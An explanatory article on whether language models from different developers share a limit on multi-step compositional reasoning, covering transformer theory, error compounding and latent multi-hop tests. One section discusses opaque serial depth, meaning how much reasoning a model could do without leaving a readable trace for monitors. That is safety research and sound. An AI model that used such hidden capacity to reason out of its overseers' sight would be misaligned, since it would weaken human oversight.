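# Do frontier AI models from different developers share a ceiling on compositional reasoning?

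## What a shared limit on compositional reasoning would be

Compositional reasoning means solving a problem by combining several steps, each of which uses the result of earlier ones. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have often solved the separate steps correctly but failed to combine them. Researchers have found this failure in models from several companies, released over several years. Some suspect a common cause, because most of these models share a basic design that may limit how much composition they can do. Others think the failures diminish as models improve, at roughly the same pace across companies. To decide between these views, we first need to know what a shared limit would look like in the data.

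Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives an example. A model has two facts available: Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, and Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. If someone asks when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, the model needs two lookups, or hops, because it must find the father's name before it can look up his birth date.

Composition can also involve a very long series of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives models a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The model then receives a series of these words and has to keep a running total. Each step is one lookup and one addition, with no planning or outside knowledge, and the series can be any length. According to *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the steps should be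 easy in isolation so that the test measures only the ability to combine them.

The depth of a problem, written N, is the number of dependent steps it requires. The Chopin question has depth 2. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws a calculation as a graph and defines its depth as the longest path from the inputs to the answer. Depth differs from the total amount of work. Working out 7 × 49 by hand takes six operations: multiplying 7 by 9, writing the 3, carrying the 6, multiplying 7 by 4, adding the carried 6 and joining the digits. But 7 × 4 does not depend on any earlier step, so the longest chain has only four operations (multiply, carry, add, join).

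Depth also depends on the method. A solver that adds 1,000 numbers one at a time takes about 1,000 dependent steps, while one that adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes about ten. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a version of their task that supplies all the words at once could in theory be parallelised this way. So a large step count does not always mean that the model had to reason to that depth.

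The related subject of compositional generalisation concerns new combinations of familiar parts or rules, such as multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit number after training on other sizes. It overlaps with compositional reasoning, but a model can fail on a familiar kind of combination only because the chain of steps is long.

### Where the combining happens

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed stack of layers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. The network then predicts the next token. Developers train it by having it predict each next token in vast amounts of text and adjusting it according to its errors. To produce an answer, the model appends each token it chooses to the text and runs through the layers again.

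A model can combine reasoning steps internally or in writing. In latent reasoning, it combines them inside the network without writing intermediate steps, and the same fixed stack of layers has to handle the problem whether it needs two steps or twenty. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for what follows, so a long problem becomes a sequence of smaller ones. Theorists have proved limits for transformers that written reasoning partly lifts, and a result about one kind of reasoning may not apply to the other.

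A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, usually by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A model generation is the set of leading models that developers release at around the same time. From one generation to the next, a developer may change the size of the network, the training text, the later training and how much reasoning the model may write all at once, so an improvement between generations shows that a limit moved but seldom shows which change moved it.

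### The composition gap

A model may fail the Chopin question because it does not know who the father was. The composition gap excludes such failures by measuring how far accuracy on combined problems falls below the accuracy predicted from success on the separate steps. Researchers compute it in two main ways.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, test a model on each hop alone and then on the combined question. Of the questions where the model got every hop right, they measure the share where it fails the combined question. They credit the finding and the name "compositionality gap" to Press and colleagues (2022). The other measure uses only average accuracies. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chain two school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. If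 a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second, they expect it to solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The gap is the combined accuracy minus that product.

Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time. Multiplying the two accuracies predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% accuracy on the combination. If the actual combined accuracy is 60%, the gap is 21 percentage points. The conditional measure gives a different figure for the same failures. If both steps succeed on 81 questions in 100, and the model never gets the combined answer right by luck on the others, it fails on 21 of those 81, or 26%. Comparing gaps from different papers therefore takes some care.

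The product also assumes that success on one step is unrelated to success on the other. The two are often related, because some questions are about obscure people and both hops are hard. If each step succeeds on 90% of questions, both could succeed on anywhere from 80% to 90%. At 88%, the product measure still gives 21 points, but the conditional measure rises to 32%. Alazraki and colleagues avoid the problem with a third measure, which subtracts combined accuracy from the share of questions on which both steps succeeded and would give 28 points here. Where question-by-question results exist, they are a better basis than the product.

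A composition gap means that the model does at least one step less accurately within a chain than in isolation. Per-step accuracy, written p, is the probability of doing one step correctly within the chain, given that the earlier steps were correct. In the example, if the model still gets the first step right 90% of the time, a combined accuracy of 60% means that it gets the second right only 67% of the time after a correct first step, compared with 90% in isolation.

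### Why accuracy falls with depth

Suppose now that there is no such drop. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and one error spoils the answer. Two steps succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and N steps with

accuracy = p^N.

The 50% depth is the depth at which a model solves half of the problems. Setting p^N = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

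50% depth = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula for any success rate, with ln(s) in place of ln(0.5). It gives these values:

| Per-step accuracy p | 50% depth | 80% depth | Accuracy at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the 50% depth about tenfold. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% depth from 69 steps to 693. The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper is that such gains are small.

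It also follows that accuracy falling with depth is not evidence of a ceiling. For any reasoner with p below 1, accuracy falls as steps are added and eventually approaches zero. Dziri and colleagues argue that transformers may be inherently limited, but they note that their own argument about accumulating errors applies to any high-performing estimator. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined records of AI systems and people on mostly software tasks and found that people's success rate also fell as the tasks got longer. Ord compares this to radioactive decay. If the chance of failure per step is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

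Real models depart from p^N. If p is the probability that a step succeeds given a correct chain so far, the probability of getting every step right is the product of the per-step probabilities, even if the steps are not independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use this chain rule in a proof about systems that check and keep partial results. But p^N assumes that p stays the same along the chain and that the model does not recover from its errors, and both assumptions can fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few tokens in a long answer carry much risk, so accuracy may fall far more slowly than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning did worse on later steps when earlier mistakes were in view.

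One also cannot recover p from a curve of success against length alone. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. If half the problems in a test have steps at p = 0.999 and half at p = 0.9, average accuracy is 67% at ten steps. Squaring that predicts 45% at twenty steps, but the true average is 55%, because the model has already failed most of the hard problems by step ten. The failure rate per step stays constant on every problem.

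Zhao also ran the same problems at two lengths, and accuracy on the shared opening steps was lower in the longer version. So p can depend on the length of the whole task, which p^N leaves out, and the formula is best taken as a baseline. The 50% depth does not depend on the formula, because one can read that depth from the results of any test that covers a wide enough range of depths.

### Three meanings of "converging"

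People who say that the leading models are converging may mean that developers reach similar scores. *CodeWalk* (2026), for instance, tests whether models can work out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with its input. On chains of ten programs, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 scored 38.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 35.0%. Similar scores are weak evidence of a shared limit, because they can come from similar budgets and similar training data. Models with different limits can also score almost the same on short problems. With per-step accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, for example, two models would fall to 50% accuracy at depths of 69 and 138 steps.

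A stronger claim is that the models miss the same questions. Two models that each fail 30 questions out of 100 may share all 30 failures or none, and would share about nine if their failures were unrelated. Their scores would be the same in each case. Even a large overlap may not reflect a shared limit on compositional reasoning, because some questions are hard for everyone and some have a wrong answer in the key.

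The claim that matters most for a ceiling is that all developers' models approach a limit that stops changing. Because this is a claim about change over time, comparing models on a single date cannot establish it, however closely their scores or errors agree.

### Three rival explanations

The first explanation is a fixed shared ceiling, meaning a limit on depth or accuracy that is similar across developers and does not move with new releases. Its supporters usually point to the architecture. Quanta Magazine wrote of "a hard limit" to the models' abilities, and *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes compositional failures to architecture rather than scale. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) adds that new versions can improve a model's logical analysis without reducing its compositional deficits. *The Illusion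 of Thinking* (2025), probably the best-known statement of this view, reports that reasoning models' accuracy collapses as puzzles grow and infers "a fundamental scaling limitation". It also reports that the point of collapse differs from model to model, so the similar shape of the curves does not establish a shared ceiling.

On any one date, a shared limit that moves with each release would look much like a fixed ceiling. All developers' models would fail on long chains, perhaps at similar depths, because the companies use similar methods and copy one another's advances. Under a fixed ceiling, though, the 50% depth would stay the same in the next generation. Under a moving limit, if p rose from 0.99 to 0.999 everywhere, the models would still resemble one another and still fail eventually, but at ten times the depth.

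The remaining possibility is an artefact of the test, meaning that the models fail for reasons that have little to do with combining steps. Answer keys contain errors. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the share of problems in the composition gap fell from 33–48% to 24–37% after the researchers removed problems with suspected grading errors. Models also run out of time. In *CodeWalk*, timeouts accounted for almost all of a small model's collapse at two programs.

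*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case. Each model was given several unrelated problems in one prompt, all of which it had solved three times out of three on their own, and accuracy still fell. The models wrote less reasoning for each problem, although nothing in the prompt told them to. These errors matter to a user who asks ten questions at once. But no problem needed the result of another, so the errors cannot show that models are unable to carry a result forward. A test of dependent steps can include the same loss without anyone noticing. If failures come from artefacts of this kind, they should shrink when the same model gets more room, separate prompts or a corrected answer key, without a new release.

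The explanations can be true together. A test may have the wrong answer in its key for a tenth of its questions and a time limit that catches the weaker models, while the models also have a real limit on compositional reasoning, which may be changing or fixed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, draws a related distinction between failures intrinsic to the architecture and failures of robustness, where performance changes with minor variations in a task. A single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

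## Mathematical limits on what transformers can compose

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which is the strongest reason to expect a shared ceiling. If the design limits composition, models from every developer who uses it share that limit, whatever their training data. Each proof of such a limit depends on assumptions about the network's size, its arithmetic precision and, most importantly, whether it may write out intermediate steps.

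### Faith and Fate and the compounding of errors

Much of the theory responds to experiments that Dziri and colleagues published in May 2023. They chose three kinds of problem for which they could draw the full computation graph: multi-digit multiplication, logic grids, and a dynamic programming problem. In a logic grid, a puzzle like Einstein's riddle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Dynamic programming builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. Here the task was to find the largest sum of numbers in a list without using two neighbours. For the list 4, 5, 3, the answer is 4 + 3 = 7. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell as the graphs grew deeper.

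Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that such failures are hard to avoid, because errors compound with depth as in the p^N formula. They assumed that the solver doesn't check for errors or correct them, and the result changes a great deal without that assumption.

Suppose that a correct chain goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. Accuracy then settles where the losses equal the repairs. If a is the accuracy at that point, a × e = (1 − a) × r, so

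long-run accuracy = r / (r + e).

If the error rate e is 1% per step and each step has a 20% chance of repairing an earlier error, accuracy never falls below 95%, however long the chain. Without repairs, accuracy would approach zero as the chain grew.

A solver can also reduce errors by doing each step three times and keeping the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this cuts an error rate of 1% per step to about 0.03% and raises the 50% depth from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the work. Voting does not correct errors that recur on every attempt. If a tenth of the errors are of that kind, the 50% depth stays below 693 steps, no matter how many times the solver repeats each step.

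The compounding argument applies to a solver that writes each step once and never revises it. Reasoning models, which appeared the following year, can redo a step and change their answer. How often they catch their own errors has to be measured, so the argument alone cannot establish a ceiling for them.

### One layer cannot chain two lookups

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) give a firmer argument in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. They consider a prompt that contains two lists of n entries, one giving each person's mother and the other each person's profession. The prompt then asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model has to compute f(g(x)), where g maps a person to their mother and f maps a person to their profession.

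The proof depends on attention, the part of a layer that lets one position in the text draw on others. At the position of the question, each attention head (one of several units that work side by side) gives every other position a weight and takes the weighted average of their contents:

output = (sum of weight × content) / (sum of weights).

The list of professions affects this formula only through its contribution to the two sums, however long the list is. If a head outputs d numbers, that contribution consists of d + 1 numbers. With p bits per number, H heads can therefore carry at most H(d + 1)p bits of information about the list.

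Peng and colleagues turn this into a game with three people. Grace holds the list of mothers, Faye holds the list of professions, and Xavier must name the profession of John's mother. All three know that the question is about John. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier one message but may not talk to each other. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so she must send her entire list to be sure that Xavier can answer. If the list gives each of n people one of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message. Those lists disagree about someone's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot know the answer.

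A layer that could always answer such questions would let the three of them win with only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye. So no layer can do it when

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For a layer with 96 heads, each producing 128 numbers of 16 bits, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16, or about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies once the lists have about 14,400 entries. With lists twice as long, the layer must get at least 18% of random questions wrong, and this lower bound never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

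The theorem covers one layer, but real models have dozens, so a second layer can do the second lookup after the first has found Helen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not work for multiple layers. They also give anecdotal examples of language models failing on much shorter lists, but the theorem cannot explain those failures. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) shows that one small attention layer can do a single lookup, retrieving any entry from a list of bits when the question comes last. The difficulty arises only when the layer has to search the second list before it has the result from the first.

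### More layers, and the class TC⁰

If each layer can do one lookup, the number of layers should limit the number of hops. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit of this kind in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. A transformer with L layers, in which each position draws only on earlier text, cannot compose L functions unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length. With L + 1 layers, a far smaller network is enough. Unlike earlier results on several layers, their proof does not rely on an unproven conjecture.

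It also shows very little about any particular model. The theorem applies only when H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For a two-layer network with the same heads as before, the prompt would have to be at least about 10^1,355 tokens long. The proof establishes that a model with a fixed number of layers must fail once prompts are long enough, but not that any existing model fails on a prompt someone could write.

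The other main result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which compares transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

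A transformer that answers in one pass stays within TC⁰ because a threshold circuit of fixed depth can simulate it. Threshold gates can compute each layer's operations, including averages, in a fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the stacked circuits have a fixed total depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

Theorists believe that many step-by-step problems lie outside TC⁰. One is reachability, which asks whether a route leads from one point to another along one-way links. Another is evaluating an arbitrary circuit. If they are right, no transformer can solve these problems in one pass for inputs of every length. The result has four important conditions:

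- Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is generous to real models, whose precision is fixed, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.
- The claim that particular problems are out of reach depends on unproven conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, it is still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
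- The bound is about exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, and nobody knows how long is sufficient. A transformer may solve all the short cases.
- A model that reads its own output falls outside the proof.

The TC⁰ bound also doesn't explain GPT-4's trouble with multiplication, because multiplication is in TC⁰. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point to a problem with learning instead. In some tasks, changing almost any input digit can change the answer. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Earlier work found that a transformer can represent such a function only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds for long inputs. Developers who train similar networks in similar ways could all run into this problem. It would look like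 a ceiling, but better training might remove it.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture whose training can be parallelized as much as a transformer's will face similar limits, and later proofs give this some support. A state-space model carries a running summary through the text instead of looking back at every position. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that such a model with L layers cannot reliably compose L + 3 functions unless its size grows with the number of entries. Hybrids add recurrent layers, which also carry information forward step by step, to a single attention layer. For these, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that the required capacity grows at least with √n, a weaker bound than the n log n for attention alone. It is not known whether capacity that grows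 only with √n is enough for hybrids.

### What written steps change

A model that is allowed to write intermediate steps can answer the question about John in two passes. It writes "Helen" in the first pass. The second pass starts again from the first layer with that name in the text, so only one lookup remains. Chen and colleagues show that one layer can compose L functions this way with L written steps.

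How much power writing adds depends on how much the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known reasoning problem that benefits |
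| About n | Among others, any problem that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states through a list of updates |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine. To read the current symbol on the tape, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

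For these positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine, if there is no limit on how much they write. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can.

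Other researchers have asked how few written steps a transformer needs. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite a proof that a one-layer transformer needs exactly k written steps to compose k functions, if each head attends to a single position. Under the same assumption about attention, Amiri and colleagues prove that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input for parity, multiplication, finding a median and reachability. They also trained small transformers on parity with some intermediate results left out, and the models succeeded as long as they wrote at least about one result in three.

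Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, derive similar bounds from a different model of attention and compare them with commercial systems. They also find that reachability needs reasoning tokens in proportion to the size of the input. But following a chain of pointers, the closest match to a series of hops, needs tokens only in proportion to the length of the chain. On three tasks with linear bounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced reasoning that grew roughly in proportion to the input, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced even more. Performance fell substantially when the researchers set the reasoning budget too low.

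A model with a budget of 10,000 tokens will therefore fail on chains that need 100,000, which may look like a ceiling, but the developer or user can raise the budget. A model that can run programs only has to write the right one. An ordinary computer then carries out the chain, and none of these bounds applies to the computer.

These positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a trained model will carry out each step without error.

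### What small models learn in practice

*Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study on the programme of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tests how much of this potential models reach through training. It uses cellular automata, which here are rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and the two cells on either side of it. There are about 4.3 billion such rules. The model sees ten successive rows and has to work out the hidden rule and predict the row one to four steps ahead. The test rules never appear in training, so memorising the training rules does not help.

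A transformer with four layers predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 40% two steps ahead and below 25% at three and four steps. Making the network wider hardly helped. Adding layers improved three-step predictions up to about 12 layers, but four-step predictions remained poor even with 16.

The researchers then tried several ways to extend the depth of a four-layer model:

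- Letting the transformer repeat its layers before answering improved two-step predictions but not longer ones.
- A recurrent version, which passes a memory from one segment of the input to the next, also reached two steps.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final row, while letting the model write intermediate tokens, reached three.
- Training the model to write out every intermediate row gave more than 90% accuracy at all four depths.

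The study concludes that recurrence, memory and extra computation at test time improve results but the gains remain bounded. That fairly describes the methods that kept the reasoning inside the network. But the model that wrote every row still succeeded at four steps, where the test ended, so the study did not find its limit. The failure of 16 layers at four steps also looks more like a training problem than an architectural limit, since a single layer can in principle do a lookup.

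The same study gave large language models a version of the task in words, about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 72% when predicting one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead, which implies nearly 99% accuracy for each extra round. The true scores were probably higher, because the program that extracted the answers was right only about 80% of the time. With 20 friends and a more complex rule, no model scored above 10%, even one round ahead. Since the models failed on the first round, the difficulty lay mostly in working out or applying the rule, not in the length of the chain.

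### Where theory predicts a shared limit

Researchers can now estimate how much depth a model has for reasoning inside the network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how much a model could reason without leaving a readable trace. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. The researchers break the network into basic operations on at most two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Parallel multiplications count as one operation, and adding four numbers in pairs counts as two.

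Finding the shortest possible circuit for a network is impractical, so the published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 operations in the version with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. Depth therefore grows only 2.6 times when the parameter count grows 27 times. Text length matters even less, as doubling it adds eight operations for the smallest model. These are elementary arithmetic operations, and one lookup uses many of them, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 steps of reasoning.

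In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues refined the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They find that in models with public weights it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By this measure, the room for reasoning in a single pass has changed little since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

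On tests that forbid written reasoning, models from different developers should therefore eventually reach a limit on depth, at similar points if they have similar numbers of layers, and new releases should raise that limit only slowly. Accuracy could still improve quickly for a while, because a trained model may use only a small part of its available depth. A developer could also raise the limit by changing the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the available depth in a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues expect designs that feed internal states back into the network to increase the available depth greatly.

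No theorem implies a fixed ceiling for models that can write enough steps or use tools. Their limits depend on how much they are allowed to write, how accurate each step is and how well they catch mistakes, all of which developers can improve while still using transformers. If such models stopped improving at similar compositional depths, the proven limits would not explain it. The cause would be something else, perhaps a weakness in the training methods that developers share.

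## Tests that forbid written reasoning

A model that must answer immediately can combine steps only within its fixed stack of layers, and theorems about single passes imply that a long enough chain of steps will exceed its depth. Researchers look for this limit by asking questions that require two or more facts in sequence and accepting only an immediate answer. Press and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022. Larger models knew more of the separate facts, but the composition gap, which measures how often a model that knows the separate facts still fails to combine them, did not shrink. This made it seem unlikely that larger networks would narrow the gap for other developers.

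Later tests with better controls showed that models combined facts even less often than their scores on earlier tests had suggested. Newer models then improved on the better-controlled tests too.

### Right answers without any combining

Press and colleagues asked models questions about celebrities, such as what the capital is of the country where a person was born, or who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year of the person's birth. A model can answer such a question correctly without combining facts if its training text mentions the person and the answer together.

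Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to identify the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name alone may be enough to produce the answer. Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for the people and answers in Press and colleagues' questions. The person and the answer appeared together at least once for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about capitals.

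Their own test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions and several controls. They kept a question only if its starting point and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion public documents. Companies rarely publish their training text, so these documents stand in for it, but strong results on some kinds of question held up after a further check with Google Search.

The researchers also gave each model a version of the question with the key information missing, such as one about the Olympics "in the year the person was born". If the model still answered correctly, it had probably guessed a common answer, so they left that question out of its score. They also left out questions where the model wrote down the intermediate step or listed several candidates.

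One study tested 41 models from nine families, counting only questions where the model knew both facts it had to combine. The best scores without written reasoning were 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reached 92.8% with written reasoning. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without controls for shortcuts, so shortcuts may explain most of the apparent success on uncontrolled tests.

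Success rates varied greatly with the type of intermediate answer. When it was a country, GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, the rates were 5.7% and 6.7%. The intermediate answer is a year in about 96% of SOCRATES questions, because the document search eliminated most questions of other types, so the overall score is nearly the same as the score for years.

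A shortage of layers cannot explain this difference, since both kinds of question need two lookups. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about a country appear together, or already combined, in training data more often than facts about a year. Size helped a little, as GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on the same questions. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of each other on both countries and years, so the weakness looked shared in 2024.

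### Invented facts

Nobody outside the companies can be sure that a real fact and its consequence never appeared together in the training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to finished models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question would then be where Russ's spouse was born.

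There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training examples also included the combined question and its answer, so the models could learn what the task required. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the combined questions.

Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could combine them when reasoning in writing. Without written reasoning, all four did no better than chance at combining them.

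Models from three developers failed completely at the shortest possible chain, but the failure depended on how they were given the facts. Llama 3 8B could answer some of the combined questions if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Without these exceptions, the result would be good evidence for a shared ceiling.

The model also succeeded some of the time when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught it, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for the release year of her favourite language. No document could have linked this fictional person to that year, so a score above chance has to come from combining the facts. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined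 questions correctly. Multiplying the two recall rates predicts about 64%, so the composition gap is about 44 points.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that tests of latent reasoning can overstate or understate a model's ability. Shortcuts inflate scores on real facts, while fine-tuning on invented facts may produce failures that do not occur with facts from a model's original training.

### Chains of up to four hops

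In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published results on longer chains. Greenblatt used real facts and made shortcuts unlikely by chaining facts that have nothing to do with each other. One question asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. To answer it, a model needs three hops:

1. The atomic number of selenium is 34.
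2. The 34th state to join the union was Kansas.
3. The motto of Kansas is "Ad astra per aspera".

Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. In the next hop, that number identifies a state, a chemical element or the winner of an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America contest in a given year. The answer to a later hop may be a state's flower or the day of the month on which a winner was born. Since that day is also a number, it can start another hop.

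Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions so familiar that a model may not need a separate lookup to resolve them, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

The facts themselves were easy for a leading model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and with written reasoning it got 96.8% of the full chains right. The scores without written reasoning were far lower:

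| Model | Release | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% | at or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 31% | 7% | at or near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 60% | 34% | at or near chance |

Guessing can score up to about 5%, so GPT-4 showed little sign of combining three facts, and Opus 4 did not show much more. Accuracy fell to 50% between one and two hops for both models, and between two and three for Gemini 3 Pro.

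Gemini's accuracy also fell faster between three and four hops than a constant error rate would predict. Its three-hop accuracy was about 57% of its two-hop accuracy. If the fourth hop had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, Gemini would have scored about 19% on four-hop questions, well above chance. A network running out of layers would produce a drop like this. But the four-hop questions seem to rely more on obscure facts, such as birthdays and numbers of counties, so the drop may have another cause.

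Older tests can make four-hop questions look much easier. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions from MQuAKE, a collection published in 2023. The paper's counts show that the model correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every separate fact. Many MQuAKE questions probably allow shortcuts, since a small model from 2024 is unlikely to combine facts better than Gemini 3 Pro.

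### Filler tokens and other effects of the prompt

The table shows each model's score with the prompt format that worked best for it. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, that format included filler tokens, which are extra text with no useful content. Greenblatt's filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed in the prompt after the question. The model processes every filler token, and the processing at each one can use the question, so the model does more computation before it answers.

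Filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler.

The extra computation that filler allows mostly happens in parallel. The filler is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it cannot carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer, as a written step can. Filler also adds no layers, so when a model got a question right only with filler, its failure without filler did not come from having too few layers. A low score with one prompt format is therefore poor evidence of an architectural limit.

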